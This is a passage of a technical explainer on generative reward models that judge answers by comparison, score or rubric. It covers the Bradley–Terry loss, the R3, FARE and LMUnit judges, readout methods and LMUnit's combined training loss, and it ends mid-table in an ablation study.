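# Generative reward models that judge by comparison, by score and by rubric

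## What a generative reward model is, and the three ways it can judge

A reward model rates a language model's answers so that developers can train the language model on the ratings or use them to choose among its answers. A generative reward model is itself a language model and gives its rating as text or as the probabilities of a few verdict words. With suitable instructions, the same model can pick the better of two answers, score a single answer, or check an answer against a list of criteria. Early judges (language models that evaluate answers) often learned only one or two of these tasks, as Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) recount in *FOUNDATIONAL AUTOMATIC EVALUATORS*. Since 2024, several groups have trained single models to do many of them.

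Language models need a judge because the first and longest phase of their training teaches them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the internet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, that following a user's instructions helpfully and safely is a different goal. To train for that goal, they first had people write good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them from a dataset of about 13,000 prompts. People then ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Finally, GPT-3 answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, and reinforcement learning pushed it towards answers that the reward model rated highly. The contractors who compared the results preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter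 model trained this way to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

Human judges, such as the roughly 40 contractors OpenAI had hired, become impractical in the last step. Training produces new answers at every update, and each one needs a rating before the next update can happen.

### The scalar reward model

The classic reward model is a language model with a small change at the end. Engineers add a linear layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token of an answer into a single number, r. The training data are choices: a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. To learn a number from a choice, developers need a rule that connects the two, and the usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

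P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training looks for scores that make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the resulting loss, the quantity that training pushes down for each pair:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the model gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, the predicted probability of the human choice is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the two scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. The correction is also about four and a half times as strong in the second case, so the model learns mostly from the pairs it gets wrong.

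Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same loss as scores of 2.0 and 0.5. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt doesn't change any predicted preference. A score of 2.0 therefore does not mean "good", and the loss does not make scores comparable across prompts. Recording only which answer people preferred also leaves out how much better they thought it was. Meta's Llama 2 team tried to restore that information by subtracting a margin from the score difference in the loss (3, say, when people had rated the answers 5 and 2), but according to Lambert the Llama 3 team dropped the margin because it helped less and less at scale.

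### A judge that writes its verdict

A scalar reward model outputs a single number, which gives a developer little to inspect. According to *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), scalar models compress many qualities into that number, while generative judges that follow a rubric (a written list of criteria, or a description of what each score means) make the grounds for their judgments explicit but run slowly.

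A generative judge receives a text prompt, which Xu and colleagues break into the instructions, the original question, and the answer or answers to evaluate. The instructions name the task and the rubric. The model writes a critique followed by a judgment, or only the judgment if the instructions ask for no critique. Lambert reproduces a well-known example, the prompt from MT-Bench, a 2023 chat evaluation. It instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, consider qualities such as accuracy and depth, ignore the order and length of the answers, explain itself briefly, and finish with a fixed code for A, B or a tie. Changing the instructions can give the same model a different judging task. A standard scalar model can't be redirected this way, since it takes in a prompt and an answer and always returns the same kind of number.

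The evidence is mixed on whether writing makes a model judge better, although according to Lambert's textbook, generative models tend to trail the older kind on reward-model tests. *LMUNIT* (Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues, 2024) presents LMUnit, a language model that scores answers against explicit questions. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model can find the best of several answers, LMUnit scored 82.1, against 76.7 for the strongest non-generative model in the comparison. It did so with a question written specially for each part of the test, and scored 78.1 with one general question. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark in which each prompt calls for a particular style of answer. There, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters did better, ordering 69.97% of pairs correctly, against 66.81% for a 7-billion-parameter generative model in its best set-up.

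### One question judged three ways

Suppose a user asks, "At what temperature does water boil at sea level, and why is it lower on a mountain? Use at most two sentences."

Answer A: "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level. On a mountain the air is colder, so water boils at a lower temperature."

Answer B: "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level. Air pressure falls with height. Under lower pressure, water turns to vapour at a lower temperature."

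A obeys the length limit and gives the wrong reason. B gives the right reason in one sentence too many. A judge could handle the case like this:

| Kind of judging | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | The request, both answers, an instruction to choose | "B", perhaps after a short explanation |
| Pointwise | The request, one answer, a description of the scores 1 to 5 | "2" for A; in a separate run, "4" for B |
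| By criteria | The request, one answer, and the tests: gives 100 °C; names lower air pressure as the cause; keeps to two sentences | A: yes, no, yes. B: yes, yes, no |

Choosing B over A doesn't show whether B is good. The score of 4 gives a rough indication of that, but doesn't identify the flaw. The criteria do identify it, but someone has to write them and decide how much each one matters. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses a common method to turn such verdicts into a score, dividing the total weight of the criteria an answer meets by the total weight of all the criteria. With equal weights, A and B tie at 0.67, which is clearly wrong here. If the criterion about the cause counts three times as much as each of the other two, A gets 0.4 and B gets 0.8.

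Verdicts on individual criteria can be added up to give a score, and two scores can be compared to give a preference, but a preference does not show which criteria an answer met, as Xie, Zhao and colleagues observe in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A pointwise judge assesses each answer on its own, so its verdict cannot change with the other answers or their order, a property that *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) builds on. Pairwise judges, however, often favour an answer because of its position in the prompt.

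The categories overlap in practice. A pairwise judge can also use a rubric, and some judges grade each criterion from 1 to 5 instead of answering yes or no. Saad-Falcon and colleagues use the term "natural language unit test" for a criterion written as one explicit question about an answer and scored by itself.

### Which use calls for which kind

Comparisons are well suited to ranking. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends pairwise models where relative quality matters more than an absolute score, although the number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of answers. Zhou and Li ran the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in several judging formats, and its accuracy depended on the format. It ordered 58.23% of pairs correctly when it judged the candidate answers as a list, but only 43.77%, worse than a coin toss,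 when it scored each answer alone. Ties probably explain part of the lower figure, because a coarse scale often gives two answers the same score and the metric counts a tie as a failure.

Reinforcement learning usually requires a number for each answer to set how strongly that answer is reinforced. Pointwise scores and weighted criteria supply this number directly. Comparisons take more work to convert into a number, but they may lead to better models. *MatrixReward* (2026) compares answers with one another on each criterion and calculates rewards from the results. Models trained this way averaged 63.02 over four benchmarks, compared with 57.86 when the same method used independent absolute scores.

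Developers need criteria for error analysis. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had 16 researchers and engineers use LMUnit alongside ordinary language-model judges for a day or two. The participants identified an average of 7.4 kinds of error with LMUnit and 3.2 with the ordinary judges. They knew which tool they were using, so enthusiasm may have inflated the gap. A smaller experiment in the same paper is harder to dismiss because it tested the criteria without the model. Fifteen annotators compared answers to 20 queries. Agreement was barely above chance among those who simply picked a favourite (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement), but reached 0.52 among those who first answered specific questions about each answer.

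### The case for one model, and the worry

Much of the argument for a single judge is about data. Human preferences, 1-to-5 ratings and yes/no labels all carry information about what makes an answer good, and a model that learns from only one of them wastes the rest. The same answers can also be used for several tasks. Xu and colleagues sampled up to 20 answers to each of many questions with known solutions, graded them, and used them both as pairs of one right and one wrong answer and as single answers for the judge to mark right or wrong. Their full training set has 2.5 million examples across five judging tasks.

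A team that ranks answers, runs reinforcement learning and looks for errors would rather maintain one system than three. The user also controls the criteria. Saad-Falcon and colleagues argue that neither of the older options was enough, because a general language model accepts criteria in its prompt but has not learned from preference data, while a preference model has learned from people but cannot take new criteria.

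A judge's comparisons may not agree with its scores. A difference too small to show on a five-point scale can still decide a comparison. Scoring also needs a standard that stays the same from one prompt to the next, which the Bradley–Terry loss, as shown above, does not provide. One model might then give both answers a 4, or even score A above B, and still choose B when it compares them. *FairJudge* (2026) trains against this by giving the judge a reward of 2 in pairwise training when its choice matches the order of the two answers' reference scores, and 0 otherwise.

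### SFT, DPO and GRPO

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example outputs token by token. The loss is the sum of −log P(token) over the example output, where each probability depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. For a judge, the example output is a verdict, often preceded by a rationale (the written reasons for it). Datasets rarely include good rationales, so developers take them from a stronger model or keep the judge's own attempts that ended in the right verdict. When the verdict is a score and the correct token is "5", the loss penalizes probability placed on "4" as much as probability placed on "1", even though 4 is closer to 5.

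Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of outputs. For a judge, a pair might be two written evaluations of the same case, one ending in the right verdict and the other in the wrong one. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can skip the separate reward model and apply the Bradley–Terry loss to the language model itself. The score of an output becomes β · log(p / p₀), where p is the probability that the model in training gives the output, p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before training, and β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from that copy. Each update makes the better output more probable and the worse one less probable, and the effect is strongest when the model scores the worse output higher.

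Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the model produces several outputs, and each output receives a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. With rewards of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, the average is 0.5, and the adjusted values are about +1.73 for the first output and −0.58 for each of the others. Training then makes the first output more likely and the rest less likely. If all four rewards are equal, the adjusted values are all zero and provide no training signal, which is one reason a judge that gives every output the same score is a poor source of rewards. Developers use GRPO both to train judges, rewarding correct verdicts, and to train other models, using a judge's scores as the rewards.

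### What the benchmarks measure

Several benchmarks correct for position bias by measuring consistent accuracy. The judge evaluates each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and gets credit only if it picks the right answer both times. Random guessing scores 25% on this metric, compared with 50% on ordinary pairwise accuracy.

| Benchmark | What the judge evaluates | What the figure means |
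|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Pairs of answers in chat, reasoning and safety | Share of pairs where the judge agrees with the human preference |
| RewardBench 2 | One good answer against several rejected ones, in areas such as factuality, maths and safety | Mainly the share of prompts where the good answer comes first; guessing gives about 25% |
| JudgeBench | Pairs of GPT-4o answers to problems in maths, code, logic and knowledge | Consistent accuracy |
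| RM-Bench | Pairs with a subtle but important difference, in several styles | Pairwise accuracy, including cases where style favours the worse answer |
| PPE Correctness | Pairs of answers to tasks with objectively right answers | Pairwise accuracy |
| FLASK | Single answers, on 12 skills | Pearson correlation with human ratings from 1 to 5 |
| BiGGen Bench | Single answers, on 77 tasks | Pearson correlation with human ratings from 1 to 5 |
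| InfoBench | Whether an answer follows particular instructions | Share of yes/no verdicts that match the experts' consensus |
| LFQA | Pairs of long answers to questions | Share of pairs where the judge agrees with the expert's preference |
| ProcessBench | A maths solution, step by step | An F1 score that balances finding the first wrong step against recognising error-free solutions |

Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1, though some papers multiply it by 100, so 0.72 and 72 are the same result. A judge that rates every answer exactly one point higher than people do would still have a correlation of 1, so a high correlation on FLASK does not prove that a judge's 4 means the same as a person's 4.

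Strong models score closer to the maximum on some pairwise tests than on others. In Xu and colleagues' 2025 comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 93.8 on RM-Bench and 84.86 on JudgeBench. Zhou and Li object that benchmarks such as RewardBench and RM-Bench assume one standard of quality for every user. In their own test, each prompt specified a style and came with four candidate answers. The best of 24 reward models picked the answer in the right style only 49.27% of the time.

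## One prompt format for every judging task, and how the verdict is read out

A judge that compares, scores and checks answers with the same weights needs a prompt that makes clear which of these jobs to do. Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *R3*, reduce all three to one mapping. R3 is a family of open judges, mostly with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and each of them computes

f(t, i, a, r) = (e, s)

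Here t is the task instruction (what to judge), i is the input (usually the user's request), a is the answer or answers, and r is the rubric. The model returns an explanation e and a score s. Only a and s change form between types of judging. In pointwise judging, a holds one answer and s is a whole number from 1 to 5. In pairwise judging, a holds two answers and s is the model's choice between them. In binary judging, which asks whether an answer is correct or acceptable, a holds one answer and s is "true" or "false".

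The prompt templates follow the same plan. In short form they look like this:

| Field | Pointwise | Pairwise | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | What to judge, such as factual accuracy | The same | The same |
| Input | The user's request | The same | The same |
| Response | One answer | Response 1 and Response 2 | One answer |
| Rubric | A description of each score from 1 to 5 | What choosing each response means | What "true" and "false" mean |
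| Output | Explanation, then a number | Explanation, then "Response 1" or "Response 2" | Explanation, then "true" or "false" |

The same model can both score and compare answers to the question about boiling water from the previous section. To score answer B, a developer puts the question under "Input", B under "Response", and five descriptions of quality under "Rubric". To compare B with A, the developer adds A and replaces the five descriptions with two lines about the labels.

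Those two lines contain hardly any criteria. One version of the pairwise rubric reads "Response 1 is the preferred choice over Response 2", followed by the same sentence with the responses swapped, so the model has to get the actual criteria from the task field. Anugraha and colleagues picked the wording at random from three versions to keep the model from depending on one phrasing. Even so, training without rubrics hurt comparisons more than one would expect from text with so little content. A 14-billion-parameter R3 trained without them had an accuracy of 76.3 on the pairwise test RM-Bench, compared with 83.5 with them.

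Some judges of the period did not support all three formats. According to the comparison in *R3*, RM-R1 handled only pairs, and Prometheus 2 handled pairs and scores but not true-or-false judgments.

*MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025), the multilingual successor trained on 72 languages, keeps the four inputs and adds a reasoning trace to the output, before the explanation and the score. The team also had to choose which languages to use for the prompt and the reasoning, since an answer in Swahili, for example, can be judged with a rubric and reasoning in English. They tried several combinations and found that English remained the strongest language for both the prompt and the reasoning, although training narrowed the gap.

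### Variations on the format

FARE, the pair of judges from Xu and colleagues, extends the same format to two more tasks. When the task is to find a mistake in a piece of mathematics, the prompt divides the answer into numbered steps, and the verdict is the number of the faulty step, or −1 if every step is sound. When the task is to check an answer against a known solution, the prompt includes the solution as a reference. The instructions alone define FARE's labels, so "[A]" can mean that the first answer is better, in a comparison, or that the answer agrees with the reference, in a check against one.

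LMUnit always takes one unit test, one user prompt and one answer as input, so it has no pairwise prompt. To compare two answers, a program runs the model once on each and picks the answer with the higher score. This avoids position bias, but the scores have to be fine-grained enough to separate two answers of similar quality.

A unit test can be a question alone or include a description of each score and a reference answer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured how much these additions help the 70-billion-parameter LMUnit agree with human ratings. With the question alone, the correlation was 67.20 on FLASK and 61.01 on BiGGen Bench. With both additions, it rose to 72.03 and 67.69. Adding the score descriptions alone helped on BiGGen Bench (66.39) but slightly hurt on FLASK (65.76). LMUnit's headline results on these two benchmarks therefore rely partly on reference answers, which developers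 usually won't have when judging new answers to open-ended requests.

### Turning one kind of verdict into another

LMUnit's way of comparing answers is one case of a general rule, which Xie and colleagues set out formally in their August 2026 paper on small judges. The rule starts from the weighted rubric score of the previous section. In symbols, with wⱼ for the weight of criterion j, and zⱼ equal to 1 if answer y to question q meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

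R(q, y) = Σ wⱼzⱼ / Σ wⱼ

and the preference between two answers follows directly:

A is preferred to B if and only if R(q, A) > R(q, B)

If the two scores are equal, the result is a tie. Both answers must face the same rubric, or the comparison means nothing.

The reverse conversion is impossible because a preference does not record which criteria each answer met. Xie and colleagues give the example of a rubric with one criterion for the correct final answer and another for supporting reasoning.

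With two criteria, each answer can be labelled in four ways, so a pair has 16 possible combinations. If the criteria have equal weight, A wins in five of them. Someone who knows only that A won can't tell whether it met both criteria or just one, or which one. Another six combinations are ties, including the one where A gives the right answer without reasoning and B reasons well but reaches a wrong answer.

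Converting labels into a comparison can also hide errors in the labels. Xie and colleagues had a human annotator check the labels GPT-4o had assigned to 100 answers. The annotator agreed with 90.9% of the labels, weighted by importance, but agreed on the better answer in 96.0% of the 50 pairs. The researchers had picked pairs with different GPT-4o scores, which excluded some of the closest comparisons. Still, a judge can mislabel a fair number of criteria and get most comparisons right, so high pairwise accuracy is weak evidence that its judgments on individual criteria are reliable.

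Some rubrics give negative weights to pitfalls, which are things an answer should not do. The formula doesn't work with negative weights, so Xie and colleagues rewrite each pitfall as a criterion that an answer meets by avoiding the fault, and they use the absolute value of the weight. A higher score then always means a better answer.

### Reading a number out of a language model

A scalar reward model outputs a score directly, but a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each step, so a developer has to decide how to turn those probabilities into a score.

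The simplest method is to have the model write its verdict and a program search the text for it. This works with any model, including one that gives its users only text, but it fails when the model ignores the requested format. Xie and colleagues saw this with Rubric-RM, a pairwise judge that they tested on two sets of scientific and general questions. Its best accuracies were 0.322 and 0.487 when they counted unreadable outputs as wrong, and 0.575 and 0.670 when they excluded those outputs, so much of its apparent weakness was due to formatting.

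For a yes-or-no criterion, a developer can skip the writing and look at the probabilities of the two words. Xie and colleagues take the difference between their logarithms,

Δ = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

and convert it to a number between 0 and 1 with the same function σ that appears in the Bradley–Terry model. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, then Δ is 1.10 and σ(Δ) is 0.75. That is simply 0.6 divided by 0.8, the share of "Yes" once all other tokens drop out. The result can take the place of zⱼ in the rubric formula.

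Scoring each criterion by the probability of "yes" preserves differences that a written verdict loses. Suppose two criteria have equal weight, and the probabilities of "yes" are 0.9 and 0.4 for one answer and 0.7 and 0.2 for another. The written verdicts would be "yes" and "no" for both answers, so each would score 0.5. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.65 and 0.45.

In Xie and colleagues' tests with untrained Qwen3 models, reading the probabilities worked better than reading the written verdict at every size. On general questions, the model with 1.7 billion parameters labelled 51.8% of criteria correctly (weighted by importance) when it wrote its verdicts, and 76.6% when the researchers read the probabilities. With 8 billion parameters, the figures were 88.8% and 90.7%. On science questions, the smaller model did badly either way, scoring 0.443 and 0.449 on a measure that gives equal weight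 to "met" and "not met".

For a third readout, which bypasses the vocabulary, the researchers trained a small linear classifier on the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, it reached 0.835 on the same science questions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the classifier was trained on GPT-4o's labels and the test measured agreement with GPT-4o. But when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model to write GPT-4o's verdicts, its written answers reached only 0.708. The model's internal state evidently carried information about the criteria that did not reliably appear in its written answers.

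### The expected score

For a scale with more than two values, the equivalent of the yes-probability is the expected score, the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. LMUnit's training examples use scores from 1 to 5, but the formula allows for seven values:

ŷ = Σ k · P(score = k), for k from 0 to 6

Suppose a judge gives answer 1 a probability of 0.2 for a score of 3, 0.5 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 5. It gives answer 2 a probability of 0.1 for a 2, 0.3 for a 3 and 0.6 for a 4. If the judge always writes the most probable score, it writes "4" for both. The expected scores are

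answer 1: 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1

answer 2: 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.5

so answer 1 is clearly ahead. Drawing the written score at random from the same probabilities would not solve the problem. One draw for each answer would put answer 1 ahead 52% of the time, produce a tie 36% of the time, and put answer 2 ahead the other 12%.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested both readouts on the 70-billion-parameter LMUnit:

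| Benchmark | Expected score | Written score |
|---|---|---|
| FLASK (correlation) | 72.03 | 69.39 |
| BiGGen Bench (correlation) | 67.69 | 65.80 |
| Internal unit tests (yes/no accuracy) | 93.63 | 92.92 |
| InfoBench (yes/no accuracy) | 89.00 | 86.62 |
| RewardBench (pairwise accuracy) | 91.56 | 70.24 |
| LFQA (pairwise accuracy) | 76.15 | 68.46 |

The expected score did better on every benchmark, slightly on the first four and much better on RewardBench. Ties probably explain the large gap on RewardBench, although the paper does not break it down. Rounding 4.1 to 4 barely changes a correlation over hundreds of answers, but in a comparison it can erase the only difference between the two answers' scores. For ties to explain the whole gap, at least 21% of the RewardBench pairs must have tied if a tie counts as a failure, or at least 43% if it earns half a point.

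Expected scores are almost never exactly tied. That suits a benchmark in which one answer is always better, but when two answers are equally good, the judge will still rank one slightly above the other. LMUnit's training partly accounts for this with a loss that pulls the two expected scores together when people called a pair a tie. A developer who wants the judge to declare ties would have to choose a minimum difference between scores and treat anything smaller as a tie.

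The test probably makes the expected score look slightly better than it is, because LMUnit was trained on that quantity. A judge trained only to write scores may have less informative probabilities. The expected score also hides how spread out the judge's probabilities are. An answer with equal probabilities of a 2 and a 5 gets 3.5, the same as answer 2 above, even though their probabilities are quite different.

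Reading out LMUnit's score takes negligible compute, because the score appears by about the fifth token of the output and the program needs only the probabilities at that point.

### Does it help to write the reasons first?

Everything so far assumes that the judge gives its score at once. Many judges write a rationale first, in the hope that working through the case leads to a better verdict. The results point in both directions:

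| Judge | Test | Verdict after writing | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit-70B | Average of RewardBench, BiGGen Bench and FLASK | 70.0 | 77.1 |
| FARE-8B | Average of five pairwise benchmarks | 66.0 | 69.2 |
| FARE-8B | ProcessBench | 63.5 | 63.7 |
| FARE-20B | Average of five pairwise benchmarks | 72.6 | 72.1 |
| FARE-20B | ProcessBench | 84.4 | 73.3 |

Writing rationales at test time lowered LMUnit's score by about seven points. Training on rationales did not lower the score. A version trained without them averaged 76.9, which is 0.2 points lower, so they may have helped slightly, but the difference is too small to rely on.

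The readout may be one cause. The probability of each score depends on all the text before it, including the rationale. Once the model has written that an answer is "mostly accurate with one minor omission", nearly all the probability may settle on 4. The expected score is then almost the same as a written 4, and the fine distinctions are lost. LMUnit's RewardBench result is consistent with this. With rationales it scored 83.8, between the 91.6 it got from expected scores and the 70.2 it got from written ones.

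Lost precision can't explain the results on FLASK and BiGGen Bench, where LMUnit scored 64.2 and 62.1 with rationales, but 69.4 and 65.8 with plain written scores and no rationale. The rationales must have made the model's judgments worse.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues suggest that this can happen because LMUnit learned to write rationales by imitating those of a stronger model, and nothing in that training ensures that the text improves the score that follows. Even so, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded 400 of LMUnit's rationales for clarity, coverage and faithfulness to the score, it gave them about 92% of the marks it gave its own.

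The team then used DPO to train LMUnit to favour rationales that led to correct scores, and tried three ways of making the training pairs. In the first, a stronger "teacher" model revised LMUnit's own rationales so that they gave more accurate scores. In the second, the teacher adjusted the rationales for two answers to match which answer was better. The third used rationales written by the teacher, treating those that reached the known score as good examples and the others as bad. The third method worked best, raising the average from 70.0 to 71.1, while the other two reached 70.3 and 70.4. Even the best gain made up less than a sixth of the drop in the average caused by having the model write rationales.

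FARE-8B also did better without a critique on all five pairwise benchmarks. The gain was largest on When2Call (80.3 to 86.6), which tests whether a model should call a tool, answer directly, ask a question or refuse. Without a critique, FARE-20B's pairwise average hardly changed, because a gain on When2Call (76.7 to 89.1) offset losses on the other four benchmarks. Its score on ProcessBench, which tests step-by-step maths, fell by 11 points.

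In this test, FARE-8B skipped only its critique, while FARE-20B also skipped the private reasoning that its parent, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, normally produces before it answers. Xu and colleagues suspect that the parent's training strongly ingrained this reasoning, and that removing it hurts performance even in a model trained to give verdicts directly.

R3 offers some support for this idea. Anugraha and colleagues trained versions of their 14-billion-parameter judge with parts of the output removed. Without the short explanation, accuracy on RM-Bench barely changed, from 83.5 to 83.1. Without the longer reasoning, it fell to 71.2, which is lower than the 81.5 scored by the original Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model with no training as a judge.

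This suggests that the parent model matters most. LMUnit-70B comes from Llama 3.1, which does not reason at length before answering, and FARE-8B comes from a Qwen3 base model without reasoning training. For these two, the rationale is an extra step that can introduce errors. For FARE-20B and the larger R3, reasoning is part of how the model normally reaches an answer. The task also seems to matter, since checking a proof step by step requires calculation and choosing between tool calls may not. But the task can't fully explain the difference, because FARE-8B did equally well on ProcessBench with and without a critique. Settling this would require training a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model on the same judging data and reading out their verdicts in the same way, which none of these papers does.

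Judges may also need reasoning less in practice than benchmarks suggest. When FARE-20B picked the best of ten answers to problems from the MATH dataset, it did slightly better without a critique for each of the four models that wrote the answers. For example, the answers it chose from Llama 3.1 8B were right 50.8% of the time without critiques and 49.9% with them.

### Voting over several verdicts

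A single rationale can lead a judge to the wrong verdict, and a natural remedy is to sample many and take a vote. Xu and colleagues tried this on PPE Correctness, with 32 sampled verdicts per pair. FARE-20B gained up to 3.3 points on the part drawn from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. On MBPP+, a set of programming problems, voting lowered the scores of both FARE models, from 59.3 to 57.3 for the larger and from 55.7 to 54.9 for the smaller.

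Other judges show gains of a similar size. J1-70B, a judge trained with reinforcement learning, went from 72.8 to 73.6 on the whole benchmark. DeepSeek-GRM, with 27 billion parameters, improved more, from 59.8 to 63.2, but it used a second model, MetaRM, to rate the sampled judgments instead of taking a plain vote. More than half of that improvement came from the benchmark's instruction-following section, where accuracy rose from 59.8 to 70.4.

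Voting has modest effects because it helps on some pairs and hurts on others. If a judge picks the right answer to a particular pair 60% of the time, the majority of 31 independent votes is right about 87% of the time, but if the judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 13% of the time. Voting makes the judge more consistent, which helps only if the pairs it tends to get right outnumber those it tends to get wrong. On MBPP+, both FARE models started not far above the 50% that guessing would give, so there may have been many pairs they tended to get wrong. J1-8B started lower still, at 53.1, and gained 1.5 points, so a low starting point doesn't always lead to a loss.

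Scores can be averaged, just as verdicts can be put to a vote. The mean of many scores sampled without rationales approaches the expected score, which LMUnit can compute in a single pass. A judge that has to reason first can't get the expected score from one pass, because each rationale leads to its own set of probabilities. Saad-Falcon and colleagues put a typical rationale at 100 to 200 tokens, so sampling 32 of them would take 3,200 to 6,400 tokens per verdict, while LMUnit needs only a handful.

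## Training with three losses at once: the LMUnit model

LMUnit can give a useful expected score in one pass because its developers trained it on that score directly, using both ratings and comparisons. Saad-Falcon and colleagues, of Contextual AI and Stanford University, published the first version in December 2024. They started from instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They later added a 72-billion-parameter version built on Qwen2.5 and results on a benchmark from 2025.

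### Four kinds of training data

Most judgment datasets contain either ratings of single answers or preferences between two answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues use both kinds, and they make a second version of each by adding a unit test, so that the judgment is about one stated quality instead of the whole answer.

| Type of data | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Prompt, answer | Score |
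| Preference | Prompt, two answers | The better answer, or a tie |
| Unit test rating | Unit test, prompt, answer | Score, sometimes after a rationale |
| Unit test preference | Unit test, prompt, two answers | The answer that does better on the test, sometimes after a rationale for each |

LMUnit has no pairwise prompt, but it can still learn from people's comparisons, because the training program runs it on each answer separately and then compares the two expected scores.

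The team used language models to make the unit test data. First, a model writes several tests for a prompt, sometimes after seeing one or two answers so that the tests cover details. Next, it writes new answers that satisfy a test to different degrees. For the question about boiling water, a test might ask whether the answer names lower air pressure as the cause. One answer might explain the effect of pressure, another mention pressure only in passing, and a third give the cold as the cause. Finally, the answers get scores from 1 to 5, and for some of them a model also writes a rationale that ends in the score.

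If the original dataset already had a score for an answer, the rationale must lead to that score. This preserves the original ratings, but the model then has to write a rationale for a score it was given. That may be one reason why LMUnit's rationales read well but make its scores worse.

The final mixture has four sources:

| Source | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 50,000 pairs | Ratings on five qualities |
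| Prometheus | 10,000 single answers | Ratings |
| Synthetic, without rubrics | 11,000 pairs | Ratings and rationales |
| Synthetic, with rubrics | 13,000 single answers | Ratings and rationales |

LMUnit's training ran for 2,000 steps of 64 examples each, or 128,000 examples counting repeats. If a pair counts as one example, training used each example about one and a half times.

### The combined loss

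The first loss is ordinary SFT, which covers the rationale (if there is one) and the score. With u for the unit test, p for the prompt, r for the answer and xₜ for the token at position t of the output, it is

L_sft = −Σ log P(xₜ | u, p, r, earlier tokens)

The second is the squared error, which compares the expected score ŷ with the correct score y:

L_mse = (y − ŷ)²

The third is the preference loss, which takes one of three forms:

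- if answer 1 is better: L_pref = −log σ(ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)
- if answer 2 is better: L_pref = −log σ(ŷ₂ − ŷ₁)
- if they tie: L_pref = (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)²

The first two forms are the Bradley–Terry loss of a scalar reward model, with the expected score in place of r. The total is

L = α · L_sft + β · L_mse + γ · L_pref

and Saad-Falcon and colleagues set all three weights to 1. They also multiply the loss by five for examples with rationales.

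In the previous section's example, the expected scores were 4.1 for answer 1 and 3.5 for answer 2. The judge had given answer 1 a probability of 0.2 for a 3, 0.5 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 5. The losses depend on what the training data say:

| Label in the data | Loss | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 deserves a 5 | SFT, on the score token | −log 0.3 = 1.20 |
| Answer 1 deserves a 5 | Squared error | (5 − 4.1)² = 0.81 |
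| Answer 1 is better | Preference | −log σ(0.6) = 0.44 |
| Answer 2 is better | Preference | −log σ(−0.6) = 1.04 |
| The answers tie | Preference | 0.6² = 0.36 |

The SFT loss and the squared error each measure something the other misses. Suppose the correct score is 5 and the judge gives it a probability of 0.3. The SFT loss is 1.20 however the judge distributes the remaining 0.7, but the squared error is 0.49 if the judge puts it all on 4 and 7.84 if it puts it all on 1. Now suppose the correct score is 3 and the judge splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5. The expected score is 3, so the squared error is zero, but the SFT loss is very large because the judge has given the correct token almost no probability.

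The ratings also keep all the scores for a prompt from drifting up or down together, which the Bradley–Terry loss allows by itself. LMUnit has to produce scores that match a five-point scale and whose differences match people's choices.

These two aims conflict a little. When the correct scores are 4 and 3, a judge that gives exactly those scores has no squared error, but its preference loss is still 0.31, and training can reduce that by moving the scores further apart. If the two squared errors and the preference loss all have a weight of 1, their sum is smallest at scores of about 4.11 and 2.89. This small distortion would barely affect a correlation with human ratings, but it could matter to someone who wants LMUnit's scores to mean the same as a person's.

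The three losses have unequal influence even when their weights are equal. As written, the formula sums the SFT loss over every token, so a 150-token rationale could easily outweigh the other two terms, even before the multiplication by five. The paper does not report trying other weights.

### Do all three losses help?

Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained both sizes of the model with SFT alone, then with the squared error, then with all three losses:

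| Model and losses | FLASK | BiGGen Bench | InfoBench | RewardBench | LFQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, SFT | 51.31 | 59.12 | 90.29 | 83.56 | 68.85 | 74.55 |
| 8B, with squared error | 60.46 | 63.94 | 92.92 | 83.44 | 71.54 | 77.77 |
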